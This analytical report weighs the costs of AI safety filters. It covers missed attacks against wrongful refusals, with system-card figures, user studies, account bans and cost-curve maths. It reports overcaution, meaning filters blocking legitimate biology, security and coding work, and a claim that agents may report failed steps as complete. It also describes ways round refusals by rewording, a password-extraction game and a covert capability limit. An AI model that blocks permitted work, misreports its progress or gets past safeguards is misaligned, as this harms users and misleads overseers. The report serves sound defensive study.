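Developers publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) reports the recall of a monitor that blocks answers about biological and chemical threats. Testers spent about 1,000 hours attacking the models and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI simulated the monitor's decisions on these conversations and found that it missed four, a recall of 98.7% (95% interval about 96.7% to 99.6%).

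The card gives no false positive rate for the monitor, so readers can't judge how good the 98.7% figure is. For the models' own refusals, OpenAI reports both kinds of error. On its standard test, o3 avoided forbidden content at least 98% of the time in every category, and it complied with 84% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects. The monitor's test also leaves out attackers who change their approach after being blocked. OpenAI acknowledges this and relies on human monitoring to catch them.

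The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, gives neither a recall nor a false positive rate for its two-stage cybersecurity monitor:

| Source | Attacks | Benign test prompts blocked | Live refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, second system | Over 95% of held-out attempts refused | 1.50% and 26.05% on two chemistry sets | Up 0.38 points |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries | Not given | 0.05% |
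| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 98.7% of 309 unsafe conversations caught | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Not given | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-5.4 monitor is likely to flag some important and valuable uses, and it offers verified security professionals a separate access programme. It also keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report because attackers could use them. That is a good reason not to publish how a filter works, but publishing its false positive rate on ordinary traffic would help attackers very little.

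The same card also reports how the model behaves on realistic traffic without its filters. Before release, OpenAI took anonymised conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer to each, and labelled the new answers automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so about 4,660 in 10 million would not. A provider could run a filter on the same conversations to estimate what share of the violations the filter would stop, which is its true positive rate on something close to live traffic.

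Violations are so rare, however, that the labels would have to be extremely accurate. If the automatic labeller wrongly marked one in 2,000 acceptable answers as a violation, the measured violation rate would be 0.05% even for a model that never broke the policy. A filter that correctly let those answers through would then appear to miss violations. OpenAI uses its estimates mainly to look for large increases from one model to the next, and a labelling error that stays the same for both models distorts that comparison less.

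## What a wrongful refusal costs

A false positive rate counts every wrongful refusal as one error, whether the user wanted a joke or was trying to stop a break-in. Filters also impose costs on people whose requests they never block. Each cost grows with a different quantity:

| Cost | Who bears it | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Lost answer | The user | Wrongful refusals |
| Time spent rephrasing | The user | Wrongful refusals and tries per refusal |
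| Interrupted long task | The user | Requests per task |
| Lost trust | User and provider | Refusals per user |
| Users leaving for a less guarded model | Provider, perhaps the public | Refusals per user and the alternatives on offer |
| Wrongly banned account | The user | Repeated flags on one account |
| Reviewers' time | The provider | All blocked prompts, right or wrong |
| Delay and computation | Everyone | All requests |

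Multiplying the false positive rate by the number of benign requests gives the number of answers lost to wrongful refusals. Bans, interrupted tasks and loss of trust also depend on how those refusals are spread across people and tasks.

### From a rate per request to a rate per user

If a filter wrongly blocks a share F of requests and its errors are independent, someone who sends n requests has a chance of 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ of at least one refusal. For people who send 200 requests a month, this gives:

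| Rate per request | Average refusals a month | Users refused within a month | Users refused within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (filter A) | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.38% | 0.76 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (filter B) | 0.2 | 18% | 91% |
| 0.05% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 70% |

The 0.38% and 0.05% are Anthropic's live figures for its 2025 and 2026 systems. Neither is a rate of wrongful refusal per request, so the two rows show how wrongful refusals would add up at such rates, but not how many of Anthropic's users were wrongly refused.

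Real refusals also cluster among certain users. In the earlier example, filter B's average of 0.1% combined a rate of 40% for a small group of biologists with about 0.02% for everyone else. Each biologist would get about 80 refusals in a given month, while 3.9% of the other users would get any. About 4% of all users would get at least one refusal, compared with 18% if refusals were independent. A provider that assumes independence will overestimate how many people its filter affects and underestimate how badly it affects some of them. Counting refusals per account avoids the assumption.

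The same formula applies to a long task. If an AI agent sends 500 requests during a task, filter B would interrupt it at least once in 39% of cases, and a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% would in 22%. Clustering matters here too, because the requests in one task tend to concern the same subject. Most tasks would then finish without interruption, while a task about malware might be stopped repeatedly. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals cause more problems for agents than for people, because an agent can't rephrase and may report a job as complete when a step has failed. They didn't test any agents, and a developer could build one that rewords a refused request or asks its user for help.

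### What user studies have measured

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of refusing. Each of 480 participants sent eight prewritten requests to simulated chatbots and rated the replies on seven-point scales, which gave 3,840 ratings. The researchers gave each request a harmless or malicious motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes for a coffee-table book or to offend people. The chatbot gave either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a suggestion of a safer topic, or a vague partial answer.

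Participants rated every kind of refusal worse than a full answer. They rated flat refusals worst, and partial answers lowered positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. The motive alone made almost no difference. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected.

These ratings can't capture one drawback of partial answers, which Zheng and colleagues define as replies that appear cooperative but are deliberately vague and never mention a refusal. Someone who needed the information might not realise that the system was withholding it. The participants were also role-playing in single exchanges, so the study measured their immediate reactions rather than how much a refusal hinders someone with work to do.

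A second experiment varied how often refusals occurred. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mixture of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Each group saw no refusals, two or four. Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal was about 1.2 on a five-point scale, whether participants saw two refusals or four. Adding a short reason raised this to 1.91 in the group with two refusals, but only to 1.41 in the group with four, where the increase could have been due to chance. Participants preferred even false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

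Refusals also changed neither satisfaction with the remaining answers nor how accurate people thought those answers were, which is some evidence that a refusal doesn't damage trust in other answers. Average satisfaction was 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals. Replacing two of 18 average answers with refusals rated 1.91 would lower the average by about 0.16, so the refused questions account for nearly all of the drop. However, people with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused.

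These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, and a user may resent being treated as a suspect more than being told that the system doesn't know. Refusals were also far more frequent than with a deployed filter. Even the group with few refusals had a rate of 11%, more than 200 times Anthropic's 0.05%. Participants couldn't switch to a rival assistant either.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Nahar and colleagues cite an analysis by Pasch, which found that refusals on ethical grounds did substantially worse than ordinary answers. But a vote doesn't show whether the refusal was wrong, because someone who asked for forbidden help will also prefer the model that gave it. A provider that tuned its filter to win such votes would therefore weaken it against attacks.

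### Professionals whose work was blocked

The best-documented recent case comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July by an autonomous system of AI agents. Staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what the intruder had done. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. Using AI agents, they finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

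This is a clear example of users leaving for a less guarded model, but it doesn't show how much harm the refusals did, because Hugging Face doesn't report how many requests were blocked or how much time it lost before the switch. The switch also had a benefit, since no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) covered the case but took the claim about the safeguards from the company's own post. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises security teams to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, as does the SANS Institute, which trains security staff.

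Rephrasing can get some refused requests answered. In some prompts, students at a cyber defence competition had said they were authorised. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so at least 37% of the refused prompts got an answer. A student defending a live system would have had little reason to guess that mentioning their authorisation contributed to the refusal. These were models from 2024, and newer systems may behave differently.

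Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. In August the company retrained the filter, which reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests. The post adds that the model still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

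That 85% is a relative reduction, and Anthropic gives no rate before or after it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes it more narrowly, as a reduction for benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The company also claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but part of that reduction comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Under the old rules, blocking such a request was correct. Allowing it reduces refusals without making the filter any better at telling attacks from harmless requests.

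Other reports are user complaints. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes leaving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work overnight on a research task before a deadline. Codex stopped with a warning about biological research, and gave the same warning when the user asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* relays claims that false positives surged after that model's release. These accounts describe harms that a refusal rate doesn't measure, such as a lost night's work. They can't show how common those harms are, because people whose requests went through have little reason to post.

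### Bans, reviews and waiting

A filter can do more lasting damage if its flags count towards a ban. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 bans overturned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign against account bans, quotes 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals from the company's data for that period. Anthropic reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

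Anthropic reversed about 4.2% of appealed bans in the first of these periods and 3.3% in the second. These rates don't measure the share of all bans that were wrong, because only about 3% or 4% of banned accounts appealed, and people with a good case were probably more likely to do so. The number of reversals is closer to a minimum for wrongful bans than an estimate of them, since others with a good case may have given up or opened a new account, and reviewers can uphold mistaken bans. The totals also include bans for creating accounts in unsupported locations and for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, so they don't show how many bans began with a filter.

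Reviewers' workload depends on the total number of blocked prompts, including the harmful ones. Suppose staff spend two minutes reading each prompt blocked by the assistant with 10 million daily requests. At a base rate of 0.1%, filter B would require about 616 hours of reading a day, or 77 people working eight-hour shifts. Filter A would require about 2,120 people. A provider would have to review a sample instead, and some wrongly refused users would wait a long time for a correction or never get one.

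A filter that delayed each of the 10 million requests by a fifth of a second would add about 556 hours of waiting a day across all users. If each of filter B's 9,990 wrongful refusals led to three minutes of rephrasing, the total would be about 500 hours. Most people wouldn't notice a fifth of a second, so the two totals aren't equally bad. But a provider that accepts a slower filter to avoid refusals should count the delay and the extra computation as well as the refusals.

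### What the system does after a flag

How much a false positive harms a user depends on what they get instead of the answer. If the message is blocked outright, they get only a notice. Anthropic tells users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a blocked message matched patterns associated with weapons and that the filters sometimes flag legitimate queries, so they at least know that rewording might help.

Several newer systems send flagged requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 passes flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same approach for GPT-5.3-Codex, which sends suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the older GPT-5.2. The user then loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which may be close to nothing for an everyday health question but can be large for research. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5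 scored 29.0%, although those scores cover all tasks, not just those a filter would flag.

Anthropic also sells the same model with two levels of safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, the public version. The public version ran with its normal safeguards, and when they intervened on a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it. The 5.1-point gap probably comes mostly from these handovers, though some of it could be chance. On another test, OSWorld 2.0, the public version scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. A false positive does more harm when it ends the task than when another model takes over.

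The harm from a wrongful handover also depends on how long it lasts. OpenAI first checked whole accounts and said it planned to check single requests instead in most cases. Under an account-level check, one mistake can leave a user with the weaker model for many later requests, until they verify their identity. A per-request false positive rate would miss most of that harm.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that made the model less effective at requests about developing advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible handover to Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the company said that hidden safeguards can be narrower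 and have very few false positives because attackers can't probe them as easily. A low false positive rate didn't prevent the loss of trust. If users know that a hidden safeguard may be weakening a model's answers, they can suspect it after any poor answer, including the many that have nothing to do with a safeguard.

Human review suits decisions that can wait. OpenAI lets Codex users report mistaken handovers. These reports may improve the filter later, but they don't give the user an immediate answer.

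Verified access for professionals goes furthest towards solving the problem of clustering. In the filter B example, biologists receive about 8,000 of the 9,990 daily wrongful refusals. If half of them obtained an exemption, the total would fall to about 6,000 without any change for other users. The main providers now run programmes of this kind:

- OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* offers fewer restrictions to qualified security workers and companies, for systems they own or have permission to test.
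- OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.
- Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply through two separate verification programmes.

These programmes replace repeated refusals with a single application, but they leave some people out. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. A student, a small laboratory or a scientist in another country may have the same legitimate need but no way to qualify. Verification also makes an approved account more valuable to steal.

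### The case for accepting more refusals

The requests most likely to trigger a filter by mistake often come from people in security, medicine and biology, who may have more at stake than a typical user. Defenders of strict filters argue that many refusals do little harm, because someone who wanted a bit of trivia can look it up elsewhere and a handover still produces an answer. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues partly supports this, since a refusal didn't make people think less of the other answers, but it doesn't show that all refusals are harmless.

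Anthropic's stronger argument is that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. On that account, biologists were little worse off than they would have been under a delay, and other users got the model sooner. The argument justifies a temporary broad filter better than a permanent one. It also depends on Anthropic's judgement that releasing the model without the filter was too dangerous, and the false positive rate can't show whether that judgement was right. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone building a weapon could ask many of the same questions, so a filter that reads one request at a time will sometimes block the scientist or answer the weapon builder.

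Another argument is that a visible refusal deters misuse, because a casual attacker who realises the provider is watching may give up. None of the user studies tested this on real attackers. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants with a malicious motive reacted to refusals even more negatively than those with a harmless one. This is consistent with deterrence, but the participants were paid volunteers acting a part, and an annoyed attacker might try again.

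Attackers can also learn from a visible refusal which wording to change, or they can switch to another model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj) examined 8,608 repositories of open models whose safety behaviour people had modified. An attacker who moves to one of these hasn't been deterred, but the refusal may still have prevented some harm if the new model is less capable. To find out whether visible refusals deter anyone, a provider could randomly assign flagged requests to a visible refusal or an announced handover, then compare how many accounts in each group send another attack prompt in the following weeks.

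## How to include refusal costs when comparing defences

A developer can weigh missed attacks, wrongful refusals and running costs together by working out what a filter is expected to cost per request:

expected cost = π(1 − T) × cost of a missed attack + (1 − π)F × cost of a wrongful refusal + running cost

The first term is the chance that a request is an attack and gets past the filter, times the average harm such an attack does. The second is the chance that a request is benign and gets blocked, times the harm that blocking it does to the people affected.

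The costs needn't be in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as other examples. Multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change which filter is cheaper, so a developer can use one wrongful refusal as the unit. M is again the number of wrongful refusals that are as bad as one missed attack. For an assistant with 10 million daily requests and a base rate of 0.1%, these are the daily costs in that unit, without running costs:

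| M | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 500,500 | 24,990 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 509,500 | 159,990 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 599,500 | 1,509,990 |

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, filter A does five times as much total harm as having no filter. If it is 1,000 times as bad, A does the least harm of the three options.

Running costs matter most for filters that make few mistakes. Suppose a provider counts each wrongful refusal as a 10-cent loss, and a filter costs a hundredth of a cent per request to run. Filter B would then cost $1,000 a day to run, about as much as the losses from its 9,990 wrongful refusals.

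### What to count

F should include only the refusals that the filter adds. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports a 26% refusal rate with a guard model, but this includes the 8% that the model refused on its own, so the guard model added 18 percentage points.

M also depends on what counts as a miss. If only one missed prompt in five gets a harmful answer, accepting 100 wrongful refusals to avoid one missed prompt means accepting 500 to avoid one harmful answer.

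Elkan warns against measuring costs in the same table from different baselines. His example is a published table for bank loans that assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a customer who would have repaid and 0 to rejecting one who would have defaulted. The bank's cash position is the same after either rejection, so the two entries should be equal. The profit from a repaid loan should instead appear as a gain when the bank approves the loan. A provider would make a similar mistake if it counted one unit of benefit for each benign request answered and one unit of cost for each one refused. This would count each refused benign request twice, so a missed attack would need twice the weight before filter A looked better than filter B.

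### The break-even price

Without running costs, filter A is cheaper than filter B when

π(1 − T_A)M + (1 − π)F_A < π(1 − T_B)M + (1 − π)F_B

Solving for M gives

M > ((1 − π) / π) × (F_A − F_B) / (T_A − T_B)

For these two filters the last fraction is 0.049 / 0.14, or 0.35, so the break-even price is 0.35 times the number of benign requests per attack. The same calculation shows when either filter is better than having none, and when it would be cheaper to block everything. These are the values of M for which each option costs least:

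| Base rate | No filter | Filter B | Filter A | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.35 | 0.35 to 95 | above 95 |
| 1% | below 0.12 | 0.12 to 35 | 35 to 9,400 | above 9,400 |
| 0.1% | below 1.2 | 1.2 to 350 | 350 to 95,000 | above 95,000 |
| 0.01% | below 12 | 12 to 3,500 | 3,500 to 950,000 | above 950,000 |

On a balanced test set, filter A is the better choice if a missed attack is at least a third as bad as a wrongful refusal, which hardly anyone would dispute. At a base rate of 0.1%, a missed attack must be at least 350 times as bad, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is. If filter A also cost more to run, by the equivalent of 0.001 wrongful refusals per request, that threshold would rise to about 357.

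A developer who can't estimate π and M separately can instead estimate πM / (1 − π), the harm that attacks would do per benign request if nothing stopped them. Filter A is better if that harm is greater than the harm of 0.35 wrongful refusals.

### The best threshold

The comparison behind F1's implied price also gives the best threshold for a known M. If s is the calibrated probability that a prompt is an attack, blocking it is cheaper when sM exceeds 1 − s, which means

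s > 1 / (1 + M)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 10% if a missed attack is 9 times as bad, and 0.28% if it is 350 times as bad. So it can make sense to block a prompt that is almost certainly harmless. Elkan makes the same point about a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. This threshold doesn't change with the quality of the filter, unlike the one that maximises F1.

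The threshold can also vary with the potential harm. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. A provider could likewise use a lower threshold for requests about nerve agents than for requests about insults.

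Filters trained on balanced data give scores that are much too high for live traffic. Elkan's correction for a new base rate amounts to multiplying the odds of an attack by the new base-rate odds divided by the old. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the developer divides these odds by 999, which gives a 9% chance of an attack. A developer who wants to block everything with more than a 0.28% chance of being an attack on live traffic would set the threshold on the original scores at about 0.74.

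This correction assumes that only the proportion of attack to benign prompts has changed since training, and that the prompts of each kind look the same. It also needs calibrated scores. If a classifier ranks examples well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment. The developer can measure T and F at each threshold on labelled prompts, put them into the cost formula, and keep the threshold with the lowest cost.

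### Fixing one error and minimising the other

Many developers set a refusal budget, the highest false positive rate they will accept, instead of putting a number on the harm of each refusal. They then choose the filter or threshold that catches the most attacks within that budget. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds of their second system in roughly this way. A budget of 0.1% would allow filter B and rule out filter A.

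A limit on refusals still implies a judgement about how bad a missed attack is compared with a refusal. At a base rate of 0.1%, choosing filter B over filter A to stay within the limit is sensible only if a missed attack is less than 350 times as bad as a refusal. If attacks became ten times as common, that threshold would fall to 35 times, so the provider should review its limit when the base rate changes.

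A limit on all refusals, right or wrong, can also force a provider to loosen its filter during an attack. In the earlier example, where a script sends 100,000 extra attack prompts in a day, filter B's share of blocked requests rises from 0.18% to about 1%, nearly all of it from correct blocks. That would exceed a 0.5% limit on total refusals.

The reverse method is to fix the required robustness and minimise refusals. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines risk as the share of malicious inputs that a filter passes, and utility as the share of benign inputs that it passes. A developer can use these measures to set a ceiling on risk and pick the filter with the highest utility among those that meet it. With a ceiling of 5%, only filter A would qualify, however many more people it refused than filter B. The measured risk also needs to be far enough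 below the ceiling to allow for chance. Filter A missed 10 of 1,000 attack prompts, but its true miss rate could be as high as 1.7%, so this test wouldn't support a claim that it misses at most 1%.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and sets one of its two thresholds at the lowest score of any harmful text, so the filter catches all 100. A new harmful text of the same kind would still have about a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold, and an attacker could write one with a much higher chance. A single innocent-looking example in the harmful set could also lower the threshold so far that the filter blocked most harmless texts.

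The paper's other threshold, based on the Youden index, maximises T + (1 − F), which is twice the balanced accuracy. This sum gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed attacks and a percentage point of wrongful refusals. With 10 million requests and a base rate of 0.1%, a percentage point is 100 missed attacks or 99,900 wrongful refusals, so the index weights each missed attack 999 times as heavily as each wrongful refusal. At a base rate of 0.01%, the ratio rises to 9,999.

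### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, object that a single score doesn't show in which circumstances one classifier is better than another. They instead plot each classifier's expected cost across all possible circumstances. In the simplest version, both types of error have the same cost, and the horizontal axis is the proportion of prompts that are attacks. Each classifier is then a straight line from F, its false positive rate, when no prompts are attacks, to 1 − T, its false negative rate, when all of them are.

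In their example, the lines for two classifiers of credit applications cross at a base rate of 44.5%, which is also the share of positive examples in the dataset. The two would therefore have the same accuracy in an ordinary test on that dataset, although one is better at every lower base rate and the other at every higher one.

Unequal costs require a different horizontal axis:

x = πM / (πM + 1 − π)

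This is the share of the total possible cost that comes from attacks. It is near 0 when attacks are rare or mild, and near 1 when they are common or very harmful. Dividing the expected cost by πM + 1 − π puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled cost = x(1 − T) + (1 − x)F

Filter A's line runs from 0.05 down to 0.01, and filter B's from 0.001 up to 0.15. They cross at x = 0.26, whatever the base rate. Lecture slides for the course Introduction to Machine Learning explain that the vertical distance between two lines shows how much better one classifier is at that point. Using no filter gives a line from 0 to 1, and blocking everything gives a line from 1 to 0. A filter is worth using only where its line is below both of those lines.

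The graph is most useful when the inputs are uncertain. Suppose a provider believes that the base rate is between 0.01% and 0.1%, and that a missed attack is 100 to 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Then x could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.50. That range includes the crossing point, so the provider needs better estimates before it can choose. If it could establish that a missed attack is at most 300 times as bad, x would be at most 0.23 and filter B would be the better choice across the whole remaining range.

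### Net benefit

Medical researchers use a similar calculation, called decision curve analysis. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define net benefit, which in this report's notation is

net benefit = πT − (1 − π)F × w

The weight w converts false positives into true positives. It comes from asking a doctor how likely a disease must be before treatment or further tests are worthwhile. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, a ratio of 4 to 1. For a jailbreak filter, w is 1 / M.

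In Vickers and colleagues' hypothetical study, 10% of the men have dangerous cancer, and a test finds 40% of those cancers with a false positive rate of 10%. At the doctor's threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy would have a net benefit of zero.

For the two filters, net benefit is the number of attacks blocked after deducting the cost of wrongful refusals. These are the figures per 10 million requests at a base rate of 0.1%:

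| M | Filter A | Filter B | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40,050 | 7,501 | −989,000 |
| 100 | 4,905 | 8,400 | −89,900 |
| 1,000 | 9,401 | 8,490 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9,850 | 8,499 | 9,001 |

Having no filter always gives a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means the filter does more harm than good. Net benefit ranks the options in the same order as expected cost, but a reader may find "8,400 attacks blocked with no wrongful refusals" easier to understand than an expected cost measured in wrongful refusals.

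The same calculation can include running costs. Vickers and colleagues ask how many patients a doctor would be willing to test with a perfect test to find one case, then subtract one divided by that number. If a provider would run a perfect filter on at most 100,000 requests to stop one attack, it should subtract 100 from each filter's figure in the table.

Decision curve analysis supports using a medical test if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. There is no agreed range for jailbreaks. A model provider can't ask the unknown victims of an attack what they would accept, the way a urologist can ask patients how they feel about biopsies.

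### Two scores proposed for language models

The Security-Efficiency-Utility framework, from the survey by Wang and colleagues, combines five measures: the attack success rate, the share of attacks that pass the filter, added delay, added memory, and the false positive rate on OR-Bench. On each measure, the best of 13 filters scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the others fall in between. The composite score is the unweighted average of these five scores.

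Prompt Guard had the highest score, 0.83, although 60% of the attacks got past it. It reduced attack success on a small Llama 3 model from 23.7% to 16.3%. A version of GuardReasoner reduced attack success to 13.5%, the lowest of all, but had the lowest score, 0.51, because it was slow and needed a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues say that the best choice depends on the deployment, and their five separate columns are useful for choosing.

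The average has serious faults as a way to choose a defence, because it includes neither the base rate of attacks nor an explicit weight for each kind of error. The attack success rates of the 13 filters span about 17 percentage points and their false positive rates about 22, so one point of attack success counts as much as 1.3 points of false positives. At a base rate of 0.1%, a successful attack therefore counts about 1,300 times as much as a wrongful refusal, on those two measures alone. Adding another filter could change this ratio, because the best and worst results set the scale.

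A filter that blocked everything would rank first. It would get full marks for attack success, attacks passed, delay and memory, and zero for false positives, for an average of 0.80. Adding it to the comparison would lower Prompt Guard's score to about 0.76. Developers could prevent this by first excluding any filter with an unacceptable false positive rate.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a score based on whole sessions. Most of them work at Lakera, the company that sells Lakera Guard. Their score is

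V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Q is the share of attackers who never succeed during their session, and R is the share of ordinary users who finish their session without being blocked. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much weight to give users' experience.

Counting sessions takes repeated attempts into account, which can change the result a lot. Suppose everyone sends 20 requests and errors are independent. Then Q is 82% for filter A and 4% for filter B, and R is 36% for A and 98% for B. Filter A scores higher when λ is below 0.56. If one session in 1,000 comes from an attacker, A is the better choice when letting one attacker succeed is worse than interrupting about 800 users.

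The formula contains no base rate, so λ has to cover both the rarity of attackers and the harm they do. To match expected cost, a developer would need

λ = (1 − π) / (πM + 1 − π)

where π is the share of sessions that come from attackers and M is the number of interrupted users as bad as one successful attacker. This is 1 − x on the cost-curve axis. A λ of 0.5 looks like a neutral choice, but if one session in 1,000 is an attack, it values one successful attacker at 999 interrupted users.

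Pfister and colleagues measured Q with a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. They collected about 280,000 prompts in late 2024 and randomly assigned players to different models, tasks and orders of the main defences. A player who enters the right password has clearly succeeded, so the researchers needed no automatic judge. They measured R with 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 harmless ones written to trigger the defences, such as a request to put the word "BINGO" into a common code.

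In one experiment they combined three defences: a check for forbidden words, a second call to the model to look for attacks, and strict instructions to the model. They scored each rule for combining them on difficult attacks and on the 60 borderline prompts:

| λ | Block if any defence objects | Block only if all object | Best rule found | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
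| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The last column follows from the formula, since with no defence every attacker succeeds and no user is blocked. When λ is 0.75, blocking every prompt that any check flags is worse than having no defence. The best rule at that setting let through prompts that only the word check or only the second model call had flagged. With 256 possible rules and only 60 benign prompts, some of that rule's lead probably comes from fitting the small set.

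Pfister and colleagues also tested ending a session after a fixed number of blocks. With all three defences in place, ending it after three blocks stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence. How many users this limit would stop depends on their requests. With GPT-4, the combined defences blocked 1.9% of ordinary prompts and 26.3% of borderline ones. If blocks are independent, as the paper assumes, the limit would end about 0.07% of sessions with ten ordinary prompts and 51% of sessions with ten borderline ones.

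A defence can also make a model less useful in ways that R doesn't measure. The strict instructions caused GPT-4 to refuse only 0.2% of ordinary prompts, but the typical answer was about 15% shorter than without them. The game is also limited because protecting a password is a narrow task and every successful attack counts as equally serious, although the researchers suggest that developers could weight attacks by severity.

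### Unknown harms, unequal burdens and attackers who adapt

Nobody knows how much harm the worst successful jailbreak would do, so M is a guess, but the provider needs to know only whether it is above or below the break-even value. Suppose that one missed prompt in 100,000 led to a catastrophe and the rest did no harm. At a base rate of 0.1%, filter A would be the better choice if the catastrophe were worse than 35 million wrongful refusals. At three minutes each, those refusals would waste about 200 years of people's time. Most people would consider an attack that killed hundreds much worse than that, and a leaked set of offensive jokes much less bad.

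The one in 100,000 is still a guess, and it could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. But every threshold implies some weighting of missed attacks against refusals, so a provider can't avoid the problem by declining to state one. Vickers and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that nobody can use a predicted risk to make a decision without knowing what counts as high. Treating the harm of a missed attack as infinite doesn't work either, because at a base rate of 0.1%, blocking every request is better than using filter A once M is above 95,000. Anyone who believes that avoiding refusals, however many, could never justify one missed attack should oppose releasing the model, whatever filter it has.

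The objection is stronger when the harm is extreme and its probability is unknown. For weapons that could kill thousands, a fixed robustness requirement is easier to defend than a price that could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A provider might require that paid experts fail to find a universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours, and then choose the filter that meets this requirement with the fewest refusals.

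A single total also doesn't show who is harmed. Students and biologists get the refusals, while the victims of an attack may never have used the assistant. The provider loses customers through refusals but may suffer little of the harm from an attack, so its own M can be lower than society's. A filter that refused every request from a small profession could even get a better total if that slightly improved detection.

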